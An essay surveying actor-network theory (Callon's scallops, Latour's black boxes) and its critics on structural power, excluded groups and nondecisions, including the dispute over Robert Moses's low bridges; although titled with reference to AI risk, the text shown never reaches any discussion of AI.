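# Does actor-network theory overlook structural power and absent actors? The objections and what they mean for AI risk

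## Actor-network theory and the opening of black boxes

Actor-network theory (ANT) is an approach in the social study of science and technology. Its users explain how a scientific fact won acceptance, or how a machine came to work, by tracing the connections among the people and things involved. An ANT history of a vaccine includes microbes as actors alongside doctors and ministers, and describes them all in the same vocabulary. Despite its name, ANT predicts very little and is closer to a set of rules about how to investigate and what the account may include.

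Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich developed actor-network theory (ANT) in the 1980s at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation of the École des Mines in Paris, with the British sociologist John Law. In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, Callon and Latour (1981) had already refused to sort actors into large and small in advance, because they wanted to study how actors build up their own scale. In *Reassembling the Social*, the nearest thing ANT has to a textbook, Latour (2005) dates its real beginning to three studies that came soon after: his own of Louis Pasteur's microbes, Callon's of scallops, and Law's of the Portuguese ships that sailed to India. In each study, nonhuman things play some of the roles that sociologists usually reserve for people.

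### The sociology it opposed

Many sociologists of science had by then adopted David Bloor's principle of symmetry, which required them to explain winning and losing views in the same terms. They could not say that a theory prevailed because it was true, since it was called true only after it had prevailed. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, accepted this principle but objected that his colleagues applied it only to nature. They treated nature as uncertain while scientists were arguing about it, but explained the end of the argument by social classes, professions or norms, which they treated as settled.

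Callon thought this indefensible, because sociologists quarrel over classes and norms as endlessly as physicists quarrel over neutrinos. He also worried, more practically, that participants in a controversy are often arguing partly about who is involved and what each of them wants. Callon argues that when the French electricity company EDF announced that electric vehicles would inevitably spread by the end of the twentieth century, nobody could have said what the carmaker Renault's interests were. In his view, an analyst who explains the episode by those interests has therefore invented the explanation.

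Latour later widened the complaint to most of social science. He separates a "sociology of the social", in which society is a kind of stuff that explains law, religion or science, from his own "sociology of associations", in which society is the thing that needs explaining. Historians might say, for example, that the British Empire stood behind Lord Kelvin's work on the telegraph. Latour answers that the undersea cables gave the Empire part of its reach and speed, and that an Empire without them would have been a different and weaker thing. (He treats power the same way, as a result and never as a cause held in reserve.)

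### Black boxes

In actor-network theory, a black box is a device, fact or organisation so settled that people attend only to its inputs and outputs. The term comes from cybernetics, where engineers drew a box in place of any machinery too complex to show. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) introduces it with a scene from October 1985, in which a visiting computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris switches on his Data General computer and displays a picture of the DNA double helix. He worries, among other things, about whether his fellowship will be renewed, but he takes the shape of DNA and the reliability of the computer for granted.

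Latour then goes back in time. In Cambridge in 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick do not know whether DNA has two strands or three. In Massachusetts in 1980, the computer is a tangle of cables and chips, and dozens of engineers are struggling to keep it running for more than a few seconds. An investigator opens a black box by finding the moment when people were still arguing about what should go inside.

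Before a black box closes, technical and social judgments are mixed together. Tom West, who led the Data General team, got a friend to let him into a building at night so that he could pull the circuit boards out of a rival company's machine. He thought he could see the rival's cautious, bureaucratic management in their layout, and this reassured him about his own design. Watson had built a model of DNA using chemical forms copied from textbooks, but Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared his office, told him the textbooks were wrong. Watson had to choose between the printed consensus of organic chemistry and one man's word. He based his decision partly on Donohue's training and partly on the fact that, in six months, Donohue had never held forth on a subject he knew nothing about. Students today learn the structure of DNA without learning how Watson made this choice.

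### What counts as an actor

Actor-network theory takes the word *actant* from the study of stories, where a magic wand can move the plot as well as a knight can. An actant is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. Latour's test is whether the thing changes another agent's action, and whether some trial would let an observer detect the change. A television remote control passes because taking it away would change how often viewers get up. A speed bump also passes. Drivers near a school may slow down because of a sign or because a bump would damage their suspension, and Latour sees no reason for sociologists to study the sign and leave the bump to engineers.

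A second rule limits the first by requiring a *trace*, an observable effect, before an analyst may say that something acted. Latour writes that whatever "leaves no trace, and enters no account is not an agency". He aimed the rule at colleagues who appealed to hidden social forces, and he calls it conspiracy theory to invoke an unseen actor behind the scenes without proof. The rule also makes objects hard to study, because they work best when nobody notices them. A finished brick wall still keeps people out but gives a researcher nothing to record. Latour concludes that researchers need tricks for making such effects visible again, as a historian does when she takes old questionnaires out of an archive.

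The best-known and most mocked feature of ANT is the rule that analysts describe humans and nonhumans in the same terms. Callon calls it generalised symmetry, since it extends Bloor's principle from true and false beliefs to nature and society. He says in his notes that he attributes no motives to shellfish or sea currents, and that he doesn't care whether genes or a divine plan explain their conduct. Latour later mostly stopped talking about symmetry, because readers took it as advice to study nature and society evenly as two separate halves, whereas he wanted to dissolve the division. He still asked analysts not to decide beforehand that only human intentions count as action. Read that way, the rule is much more modest than its reputation suggests. It governs the start of an inquiry, and an investigator who follows it may still find large differences between a fisherman and a scallop.

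*Translation* is the process by which one actor redefines the interests of others and brings them into its project. Callon borrowed the word from the philosopher Michel Serres and uses both of its older senses. To translate is to move something from one place to another and also to say in your own language what somebody else means, and both can go wrong.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon's 1986 study applies these ideas to a scallop fishery in Brittany. By the early 1970s French scallops were running short. At Brest, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the stock. The stock in St Brieuc Bay was declining more slowly, partly because the boats there stayed in harbour for half the year. Scallops in the bay lose their coral (the orange roe) in spring and summer, and buyers preferred scallops with coral.

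At a conference in Brest in 1972, three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for the exploitation of the oceans, described what they had seen in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae attached themselves to the collectors and grew out of reach of predators, and the growers then sowed the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. No one knew whether this would work in France. The local species, *Pecten maximus*, was different from the Japanese one, scientists had hardly studied it, and the fishermen had seen only the adults they dredged up.

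Callon used the project's articles, reports and meeting records, along with about twenty interviews, to reconstruct what followed. He starts with the three researchers and remarks that where they came from and why they acted matters little at that point. He divides their campaign into four "moments" that overlapped in practice.

Callon calls the opening moment *problematisation*. The researchers asked whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself as a larva, and in their reports they described everyone else in relation to that question. They described the fishermen as greedy in the short run but aware of their long-term interest in restocking the bay. They said that their scientific colleagues knew nothing about the subject but wanted to know more, and that the scallops would survive if they accepted a shelter. On this description, all of them needed the answer and could get it only through the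 researchers' programme. Callon calls a position that others must go through to get what they want an *obligatory passage point*.

So far this existed only on paper. *Interessement*, from the Latin for "being in between", means whatever the researchers placed between their intended allies and anything that might draw those allies away. For the larvae, it was a towline carrying fine-meshed bags that protected them from starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, it was meetings where the researchers showed graphs of the falling stock, and for colleagues, conference papers.

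*Enrolment* occurs if these devices succeed and the others take up the roles offered to them. Callon describes the work in the bay as a long negotiation with the scallops. Tidal currents hindered the larvae from anchoring. Collectors rubbed against one another, and the larvae let go. Supports made of straw or broom blocked the flow of water and slowed growth. The number of anchored larvae never reached Japanese levels, so somebody had to decide how many were enough. The scientific colleagues accepted the number, on condition that the researchers credited earlier work. The fishermen's delegates consented without discussion.

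The fourth moment, *mobilisation*, concerns who speaks for whom. About a hundred larvae in the nets represented all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and the handful of colleagues who came to conferences represented the profession. Callon compares counting larvae to counting votes, since in both cases a count gives a silent population a spokesman. By November 1974 the three researchers could stand in a lecture theatre in Brest and say what the scallops do and what the fishermen want. Callon writes that "To speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak," which also applies to much else in politics.

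In the following years, the collectors the researchers put out stayed empty. The first larvae had not been representative, or perhaps they had anchored by accident. Meanwhile, the scallops from the first success were growing on the seabed inside a protective concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them, without announcing it or arguing with their delegates. Callon calls both events dissidence, because in each a population disowned the people who had claimed to speak for it. The laboratory's director and the funders began to have doubts, and the researchers went back to redesign their equipment and to campaign among the fishermen for different representatives.

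The study is persuasive as a narrative. It shows how three researchers without much authority came to speak for a whole bay. The parallel between larvae and voters is a serious one, since the biologists and the delegates had both generalised from a small sample. It is less clear how much the shared vocabulary explains. "Dissidence" describes what the scallops and the fishermen did but doesn't explain why either did it, and the reasons were surely different. Callon also notes with some satisfaction that his account brought in no actor whom the three researchers had not themselves invoked. That choice matters for everything his critics said later.

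### The difference from the social construction of technology

Readers often confuse ANT with the social construction of technology, a neighbouring approach from the same years. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker launched it in 1984 with *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, using the history of the bicycle as one of their main cases. Their unit of analysis is the *relevant social group*, whose members all "share the same set of meanings, attached to a specific artifact", as quoted in Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology*.

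For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups. An athletic young man could find the machine thrilling to ride, while a woman in a long skirt could see it as a hazard. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility. It lasts until closure, when the disagreement ends and one design becomes what people mean by a bicycle. Both approaches study the period before the black box closed, and neither lets an analyst say that a design won because it was the best.

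In a note to the scallop study, Callon explains how his approach differs from Pinch and Bijker's. His list of actors includes nonhumans, while their groups are made up of people. More important, he says, he does not take groups as given, because who belongs to them and what they want remain under negotiation throughout. At St Brieuc, for example, an analyst using Pinch and Bijker's method could begin with the fishermen as a group that had its own view of the collectors. In Callon's account, the fishermen of the bay became a group in the course of the story by winning and defending privileges, and by 1984 each was earning about £25,000 a year for five hours' work a week over six months.

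Latour admires Bijker's later work but uses the same point to exclude it from the ANT canon, because Bijker keeps the social element fixed while using it to explain how technology changes. This seems a little unfair to the method, since its users identify groups by looking for people who talk about the artefact in the same way, rather than deducing them from a theory of class.

Both approaches share that habit. For Pinch and Bijker, a group becomes relevant when its members explicitly give the artefact a meaning, and for Latour, an actant counts when it leaves a trace. People who have done neither are hard to fit into either account, which helps explain why the political theorist Langdon Winner could direct the best-known objection at both approaches.

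### What critics say it misses

Critics say that ANT misses structural power, the advantage that comes from a lasting position such as ownership or class. *What has become of critique* calls ANT "particularly ill-suited" to building knowledge of social structures. Critics also say that it misses excluded groups, the people who are affected by a technology but did not help shape it, because an investigator who follows the technology's makers will not come across them. Their third objection is that ANT misses unrealised outcomes, such as a design nobody built or a disaster that has not yet happened, because these have left nothing to trace.

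## Langdon Winner's objection: who and what is left out

Langdon Winner first presented his objections in 1991, to philosophers of technology at a conference in Puerto Rico. The best-known version, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (Winner, 1993), criticizes what he calls social constructivism, the family of approaches that explain technologies by the social processes that produced them. He includes Callon and Latour in this family, along with Pinch and Bijker.

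Winner told his readers that the school posed an important challenge and that they shouldn't ignore it. He credited it with showing that technology does not follow a fixed course and that people could have chosen differently, but he thought this was its only helpful insight. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, remarked that by the end of the article Winner had more or less reversed his advice, leaving readers with the message that they need not spend much time on the school.

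### Four complaints

Winner's first complaint is that constructivists neglect consequences. They explain how a technology arose and why one design beat the others, but they usually give much less attention to how that design then affects people's work or the distribution of power.

Winner's earlier *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986) shows how much can happen after that point. It describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine handled fruit roughly, so plant breeders produced a tougher, less tasty tomato. A constructivist could write a good history of how the machine and the tomato came to fit each other. But each harvester cost more than $50,000, which suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had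 eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Winner next objects that analysts leave some people out. Pinch and Bijker tell analysts to identify the relevant social groups, and Winner asks who decides which groups are relevant. Some people have to live with a technology without having had any say in it. Others had views but were silenced or excluded. His example is computer-integrated manufacturing, in which one computer system links design, planning and production in a factory. The models of how such factories should run left out blue-collar workers. An analyst who mapped the debate over those models might find engineers and managers disagreeing about what the system was for, and could write a lively account of how they settled it. That account would omit the machinists whose jobs were at stake, because they had taken no part in the argument.

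Winner also thinks that technological change has causes that a study of groups and their immediate aims will not reveal. These include cultural and economic patterns that outlast any single controversy, an idea that Marxist and realist theories of social structure develop further. He adds that technologies can have effects no group intended, and that people then adjust their goals to suit the machinery they have. Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford had earlier made this their main subject, and Winner resented how briskly the newcomers dismissed them.

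Winner's last complaint is that constructivists report how each group interprets an artefact but decline to say which interpretation is right. That rule is sensible for someone explaining how a theory won acceptance, but Winner objects that it leaves someone studying technology unable to say whether a machine ought to exist. He wanted the field to have a "core of moral concerns" from which to oppose a line of development.

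Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, judged these complaints mostly accurate when Winner made them, and thought most of them were about narrow scope. Constructivists had chosen to explain technical change, and they would argue that they could do so without studying the people it affected. In his view, only the complaint about deeper causes bears on whether their explanations work.

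This is too lenient on them, because exclusion can be part of the explanation. Winner recalls that in the 1970s disabled Americans organised and pointed out the buses, buildings and pavements they could not use. He attributes such designs more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. Architects could put steps at the entrance to a public building partly because nobody who needed a ramp was in the discussion. If so, a history of the entrance that lists only the people in the discussion leaves out one of the reasons for the steps.

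### How an issue stays off the agenda

Winner came to technology from political science, and his complaint about excluded groups repeats an earlier dispute in that field. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) asked who ran New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl followed decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and noted who made proposals, who blocked them and who got their way. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite was in charge. This view, called pluralism, holds that many groups compete for influence and that a group that cares enough about an issue can usually get a hearing.

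Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) replied in *Two Faces of Power*. They imagine a dissatisfied professor who resolves to raise an old grievance at a faculty meeting but says nothing when the moment comes, perhaps because he is afraid of looking disloyal or expects no one to support him. Anyone who read the minutes would think the department was in agreement. Bachrach and Baratz came to call this kind of outcome a *nondecision*. An issue stays off the agenda, so nobody visibly decides it. Powerful people can cause this deliberately, but established routines and shared ideas about what is worth discussing can have the same effect.

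A study like Dahl's cannot detect a nondecision because the analyst starts with issues on which people openly disagreed and reached some result. She chooses these issues because they have a record. For each one, she lists the participants and what each sought, then credits influence to the people who got what they wanted.

Suppose the tenants of a town want lower rents but know that the main landlord evicts troublemakers, so none of them proposes anything. An analyst who lists the issues people raise and counts who got their way on each will leave out rent, and with it the landlord's success. Her findings will be the same as for a town where the tenants are content. Studying more decisions won't help her tell the two towns apart, because an issue only gets onto her list if someone raises it.

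Winner thought that constructivists had repeated this procedure, studying machines instead of votes. Pinch and Bijker start from an open disagreement about a design and follow it until it is settled. A design that nobody dared to propose, or that no one with money would consider, never causes an open disagreement, so their method misses it. Winner wanted analysts to also ask "which decisions never land on the agenda at all".

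Steven Lukes took the argument further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The silent professor at least had a grievance, which he might have admitted to a friend in private. Lukes argued that power is most effective when people never form a grievance, because they have learned to see their position as natural or unchangeable. He called this the third dimension of power, the first two being winning open decisions and controlling the agenda. A researcher who interviewed every tenant in private would discover the fear of eviction, but she would find no grievance if the tenants had come to see high rents as unavoidable.

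Pluralists had a good answer to this argument. Infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, so an analyst who can choose which ones matter can find hidden power wherever she likes. The best reply was to compare cases. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) examined two neighbouring, badly polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against smoke in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded and dominated Gary and mostly stayed out of the debate over smoke. A study of Gary's recorded decisions in the 1950s would have found little about smoke or U.S. Steel. The comparison with East Chicago suggests that this absence needs explaining, although any two towns differ in more than one respect.

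Comparison helps less with Lukes's version. An analyst who says that people would have had a grievance if nobody had shaped their outlook has to say what they would have wanted, and she may be making it up. Callon had raised this objection when he said that nobody could have known what Renault's interests were. Bachrach and Baratz are less open to it, because they required some sign of a grievance, open or covert, and were willing to presume consensus where they found none.

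### The bridges of Long Island

Most of the argument about Winner has been about bridges. Winner noticed some two hundred low overpasses on the parkways of Long island, near New York, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built the city's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s, was responsible for them. Relying on Robert Caro's biography, Winner concluded that Moses had built them low on purpose. Poor and black New Yorkers usually travelled by bus, and the buses were twelve feet tall, so they could not take the parkways to Moses's public park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

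Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist who had written a famous laboratory study with Latour, attacked Winner's story about the bridges in 1991. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) explains his objection as follows. Constructivists hold that people dispute what a technology does, and that an analyst should treat each such claim as something to explain. Winner picked one effect, racial exclusion, and presented it as what the bridges definitely did, but somebody else could tell the story with a different effect. Winner returned to the bridges in his 1993 article. Joerges reports that Winner found semantic games of this sort frivolous when technological systems were becoming more dangerous. His reaction is understandable, because if racial exclusion is only one reading of a bridge, it is hard to say what anybody should object to.

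Joerges looked for other versions of the story, which Woolgar had not done. He found that Caro's account of the motive rested on two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Decades after Moses built the bridges, Koppelman told Caro how he had noticed that they were low, bought a yardstick and measured one. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He also pointed out that Long Island had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads, so the parkways were never the only way to the beaches. Parkways all over the United States, with one exception near Washington, excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to.

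Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and thinks that he carried out policies that left the existing relations of race and class untouched, but he doubts that the bridges themselves kept people out. Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied that the whole story was an urban legend whose truth nobody could ever settle. In his response, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) says that he never set out to prove Winner wrong about Moses. He wanted teachers to be careful with parables, and he doubted that any artefact has power by virtue of its shape. He thinks it matters more who has the authority to say who may use the artefact.

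Latour himself answered later, in a column for an architecture magazine, *Which politics for which artifacts?* (2004). He says that Moses's plans openly excluded lorries, and that reading racial exclusion into them is "some sort of conspiracy theory". This applies his usual rule about traces. His more interesting argument concerns the Paris building where he lives, which dates from the time of Baron Haussmann. Its architect put in a steep back staircase of six storeys to keep the servants away from the owners. Students now rent the servants' rooms and climb the stairs while the owners take the lift, which no architect intended. Latour concludes that designers lose control of what they build, and that a critic who treats a bridge as merely the vehicle of somebody's prejudice has gone back to thinking of technology as neutral.

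The argument is clever, but it addresses only part of what Winner wrote. Winner says he opened with cases that look almost like conspiracies because they are the easiest to understand. He then turns to disabled people, whom nobody had plotted against, and to the tomato harvester, whose inventors did not want to ruin small farmers. In his words, the technological deck was stacked in advance. Latour's staircase would fit well into that part of the chapter, since it sorts rich from poor more than a century later without anyone intending it.

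Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, writes in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* that he had always doubted the story about the bridges, though not the bigotry. History News Network recounts that in 2017 he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told Caro the truth. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, Moses's bridges average 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet, and four are under eight feet.

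Campanella agrees with Joerges that all the early parkways excluded buses, and he says the ban had nothing to do with race. The ban explains why no buses ran, but not why Moses built lower bridges than others who worked under the same ban. The measurements can't establish a motive, since he may have built low to save money. Still, they are better evidence than anything either side had in the 1990s, and Campanella got them as Crenson got his, by comparing one case with others.

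Scholars argued over what Moses had intended and paid much less attention to disabled people, although their case was harder for constructivists because there was little open controversy over kerbs and steps for an analyst to follow before the 1970s. The people whom the kerbs kept at home became easy to study only after they had organised and begun to speak out.

### Whether the charge reaches actor-network theory

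Winner takes his phrase about relevant groups directly from Pinch and Bijker, and it fits their work best. Klein and Kleinman agree with him that the idea of relevant social groups implies a pluralist view of society. They add that it largely overlooks the rules under which the groups meet and the reasons why some are stronger than others. Pinch himself later joined in this criticism. Brey also thinks that Winner was mainly criticizing Pinch and Bijker's approach, but he finds that most of the complaints apply to ANT too.

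Winner's objections don't all apply equally. ANT can in principle account for consequences, since it lets artefacts act, and something that acts can have effects that nobody planned. If its users seldom study what a technology does after it has settled, they could change that habit. But Latour deliberately rejects the search for deeper causes, because he regards power as a result that needs explaining, so on this point Winner is describing a disagreement more than an oversight.

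ANT only partly answers the objection about excluded groups. An ANT analyst does not begin with a list of groups, so she can say that the participants decide who is relevant and that she follows them. But the participants can leave groups out too. Anyone whom the St Brieuc fishermen's privileges kept out of the fishery, for example, would appear in Callon's account only if his three researchers mentioned them.

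The rule about traces is more flexible than Winner's argument implies. The professor who keeps quiet at the meeting leaves no trace in the minutes, but he may have told his wife about it, and the rule allows an ANT analyst to interview them both. The analyst can therefore find a nondecision, but the rule gives her no reason to look for one, because none of the actors she follows would lead her to the professor. If the professor had never formed the grievance, as in Lukes's version, an interview wouldn't help.

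ANT does have one tool that helps identify people who are absent. Madeleine Akrich and Latour introduced the idea of a *script*, the set of assumptions about users that designers build into an object. Latour's example is an automatic door closer. Designers who fit a stiff closer assume that users have free hands and a certain strength, so the door discriminates, in his word, against small children, the very old and anyone carrying parcels. An analyst can work this out from the door alone, even if none of these people have complained or tried to use it.

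Scripts are therefore ANT's best answer to Winner, and Aibar lists them among the concepts that have already revealed the nondecisions Winner said constructivists ignored. They work well for kerbs and steps but less well for the machinists, because a design for an automated factory assumes no machinists, and the analyst will notice their absence only if she already has an older factory in mind. Scripts also can't be used to analyse a machine that nobody built, because it has none.

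Latour comes close to conceding part of Winner's objection. He ends his column on the bridges by saying that artefacts need political representation, calling them "a material assemblage in dire need of an assembly". But he admits that we do not yet know how to bring together everybody with a stake in a bridge. Winner had asked for something similar, though he would have started with the people who were left out.

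### The replies to Winner

Aibar gives the most direct reply. He says that constructivists mostly don't do what Winner accuses them of, and already do much of what Winner wants. Their relativism is a method. It rules out explaining a machine's success by its efficiency, but it doesn't imply that every technology is equally acceptable. Aibar also distrusts the idea that philosophers should supply others with moral concerns. He says weaker groups usually know their own interests well but lack the practical means to pursue them.

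That last remark is fair within limits, and a useful check on Lukes. Aibar is less convincing on exclusion. He relies on Bijker's notion of a *technological frame*, the stock of knowledge, goals and model artefacts that the members of a group share. As Brey reports the argument, an analyst can choose to describe the frames of groups that failed to make themselves heard along with those of the winners. But the method does not require this, and the analyst must already know who those groups were. A group that fought and lost is much easier to find than one that never got to fight. Aibar does concede that groups are unequal and that few technical controversies end democratically, and he agrees with Winner that his colleagues had shown too little explicit concern with politics.

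Bijker responded to the criticism in the 1993 article *Do Not Despair* and again in a 1995 book. According to Brey, Bijker tried to account for consequences by saying that a technology has a social impact when it changes the technological frame of a relevant social group. His example is the fluorescent lamp. The groups involved settled on a high-intensity daylight version and then had to adopt new theories and practices. This definition answers the complaint about consequences but is open to the complaint about excluded groups, since a harm to people outside the relevant groups would not count as an impact.

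Bijker also argued that constructivist studies are themselves political, because showing that things could have turned out differently encourages citizens to believe they can influence technology. He admitted that stronger parties might learn the same lesson and use it better. Brey found some evidence that this happens, but none that such studies systematically help the weak. He suggested that an analyst who wants to help the weak should openly take their side.

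Mark Elam wrote a third reply, *Anti anticonstructivism or laying the fears of a Langdon Winner to rest* (1994). Its title borrows from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had attacked the fear of relativism without quite defending relativism. Elam takes the same approach to Winner, arguing that hostility to constructivism does more damage than constructivism itself. Winner answered in the same issue of the journal. Elam's argument may reassure someone who fears that constructivists have given up on morality, but it doesn't help an analyst find the missing machinists.

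Winner returned to the state of the field in his acceptance speech for its Bernal Prize, which he shared in 2020. The speech, published with a postscript as *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021), does not mention ANT or his 1993 article. He repeats the familiar complaint that scholars often describe and interpret innovation but less often criticise the reasons for it. But he also grants that much recent research exposes oppressive patterns in the big technology companies, which is roughly what he had once asked for. His new worry is that this research comes too late. Discussing Shoshana Zuboff, who spent more than a decade studying how digital companies collect personal data, he asks why the public heard no warning while there was still time to act.

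Most of the speech is about the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 until Republicans abolished it in 1995. Winner attended a couple of its meetings. The experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables, surrounded by observers, often from businesses with money at stake, who made it clear that Congress should not get in the way. Supporters of the office kept proposing that it admit ordinary citizens, with little success. Winner would now like Congress to revive it, with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts, perhaps with members chosen at random. He doesn't mention it, but random selection can reach people who have never joined an argument about technology, without the organiser having to know in advance who they are.

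## The argument that social structures limit actors in advance

Winner thought that technology had deeper causes than the aims of the groups arguing over it, but he said little about how those causes work. Sociologists and philosophers have since developed this part of his objection, and most of them criticize ANT by name. They argue that an ANT study starts too late. Before anyone tries to recruit allies for a project, some people already own land, patents and factories, while others need a wage, and these differences affect who can recruit whom.

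Critics use "structural power" to mean this kind of advantage, which comes from people's positions and not from any single act. Klein and Kleinman define the structures behind it as "rules of play", some explicit and some not, which give people different resources and options depending on their positions. They accept that people made these rules, but argue that anyone who acts today finds them already in place.

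### An employer and a job-seeker who never meet

Suppose a woman in a small town loses her job in a shop and has enough savings for five weeks' rent. Most of the jobs she can reach by bus are at a food-packing plant, whose owner lives elsewhere in the country. The plant advertises a night-shift job that pays less than her old one. She would like to ask for more money or wait for a day shift, but she works out how long she can go without wages and applies on the plant's terms. Before anyone there opens her application, she takes a worse job at a petrol station because it starts on Monday.

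The plant's owner can leave the vacancy open until spring, but the job applicant can't go six weeks without pay, so she gives up on getting better terms before they have even spoken. He has never heard of her. If he sold the plant, she would face the same choice with the new owner, which is a good reason to attribute the constraint to the two positions rather than to him. The constraint also differs from a nondecision, because nobody has kept an issue off an agenda.

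The owner also faces limits. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, recalls that Marx called capitalism a system of "impersonal" domination. Marx did not need to assume that capitalists were greedy, because competition forced them to behave in certain ways or go out of business. An owner who paid his workers far more than his rivals did might soon lose his plant.

An ANT analyst could find plenty of traces here, including a tenancy agreement, a bus timetable and the deeds to the plant. Latour would say that the owner's advantage results from connections like these. The analyst would have more trouble with what the owner could have done, which was to wait for months, hire someone else or close the plant. The woman made her decision because he had these options, although he had not yet used any of them and the only thing that had passed between them was one unopened application.

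### Powers that belong to the whole

The philosophical case for structure comes largely from critical realism, a school that follows Roy Bhaskar. Bhaskar distinguished between what people observe, what happens and the mechanisms that cause it, which he thought were real even when they had no effect. Elder-Vass (2008), in *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory*, used this framework to argue that social wholes have causal powers that their parts lack. If so, an analyst who traces only the parts will miss some of the causes.

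Elder-Vass starts with a biological cell. A cell can do things that its molecules could not do in another arrangement. A biologist can explain these abilities by describing the molecules and how they fit together, but the abilities still belong to the cell, because the molecules have them only when they form one. He says the same of organisations. People in their roles can do things that they could not do as unconnected individuals, so the organisation has powers of its own, which he calls *emergent*. Some philosophers reserve that word for properties that nobody could explain from the parts, but he thinks examples of those are hard to find, and his argument doesn't need them.

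Elder-Vass tests the idea on Latour's book about Aramis, an automated transport system for Paris that never opened. A government official in the story may speak for all of France, for a department or only for himself, and Latour treats this as a question of how large an actor the official is. Elder-Vass replies that the official could not have committed any money without a post in an organisation that had some: "No organization: no funds: no project." The reply is convincing as far as it goes, since if the ministry sacked the official, the power to commit its money would pass to his successor.

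But this argument is easiest to make for organisations. They have addresses, budgets and lists of members, and Elder-Vass points out that Latour himself treats the Paris airport authority as an actor in the same book. The job-seeker does not belong to the packing company. Her difficulty comes from the relations among many employers, landlords and households, and it is less obvious that these form a whole as a cell or a ministry does. Elder-Vass defends particular structures with particular powers, and like Latour he rejects a vague "social" force behind everything. He does count communities that enforce shared norms as structures, and he lists property and contract among the lasting institutions of Western society. The comparison with a cell does not provide an account of the labour market, but somebody could perhaps build one from these communities and institutions.

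Critical realists have a better answer to Latour's charge that talk of structure makes society seem static. Margaret Archer, for example, describes a cycle in which people begin in arrangements that others left behind, which make some actions easy and others hard. Their actions then maintain or change those arrangements, and the next people start from the result. On this view, the job-seeker helps to maintain the labour market when she accepts a low wage, but she had almost no say in the terms she was offered.

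Elder-Vass thinks that ANT has no comparable theory of why some arrangements last. John Law had compared the world to a maelstrom, but Elder-Vass points to lasting arrangements such as states, schools, armies and property, and calls the refusal to theorise stability one of ANT's gravest weaknesses. This is a little harsh, because Callon and Latour's idea of a black box describes how people make things hard to undo. It explains the durability of one device or organisation at a time, though, and does less to explain why so many of them favour the same people.

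Elder-Vass's most awkward question for ANT is why it treats people differently from structures. Latour insists that an analyst who mentions a structure must show how it was put together. A person is also a whole made of parts, yet ANT researchers usually take a fisherman's ability to plan and bargain for granted. Latour suggests that people acquire their subjectivity from outside, much as a computer acquires plug-ins, but Elder-Vass answers that this still doesn't explain how a human being can act. If an analyst may treat the fisherman as a single actor without tracing his neurons, it is hard to see why she may not treat a ministry as one without tracing its parts.

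Elder-Vass thinks that realists have done too little tracing, and that they should trace connections to find out how a structure gets its powers. But he objects when an analyst who has traced the connections concludes that she no longer needs the structure.

### What follows if structures last

In *For structure*, Modell (2020) draws a political consequence for researchers who use ANT to study accounting critically. He grants that they can have critical aims, but he thinks they play down existing structures and neglect the possibility that some arrangements are simply stable, and so overrate how freely people can change things. A reader who learns that the wage system exists only because people rebuild it every day may conclude that people could stop tomorrow, which is little help to a woman who has only enough money for five weeks' rent.

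Some Marxists found Modell's alternative insufficient. Andrew and Baker (2020), in *For emancipation*, argue that critical accounting research should put capitalism at its centre, and they question what critical realists mean by structure. Modell (2020), in *In defence of critical realism*, replies that realism remains a useful counterweight to empiricism, the habit of trusting only what one can observe. So ANT's critics agree that structures exist but disagree about what they are, which gives Latour some reason to ask for details.

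### Patriarchy, capitalism and the centres of power

*What has become of critique* defends words for social structures on more modest grounds. Apple, the European Central Bank and Eton College are not physical objects with edges, but they have distinct properties, and an account of the contemporary world would be poor without them. "Patriarchy" and "capitalism" are harder to defend, since nobody can visit what they name. The article describes how a sociologist might find out whether "patriarchy" refers to anything. She could interview people, observe them at work and run surveys, and she might find that women earn less than men and suffer more sexual violence. She would then have found a pattern in laws, customs and pay that the word usefully names, rather than a hidden object.

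The article also agrees with Latour that calling somebody powerful explains little, and that an inquiry should start from that observation instead of ending with it. This is sensible, but it gives up some of what Elder-Vass wanted. If "patriarchy" names a pattern, showing that patriarchy also produces the pattern takes a further argument.

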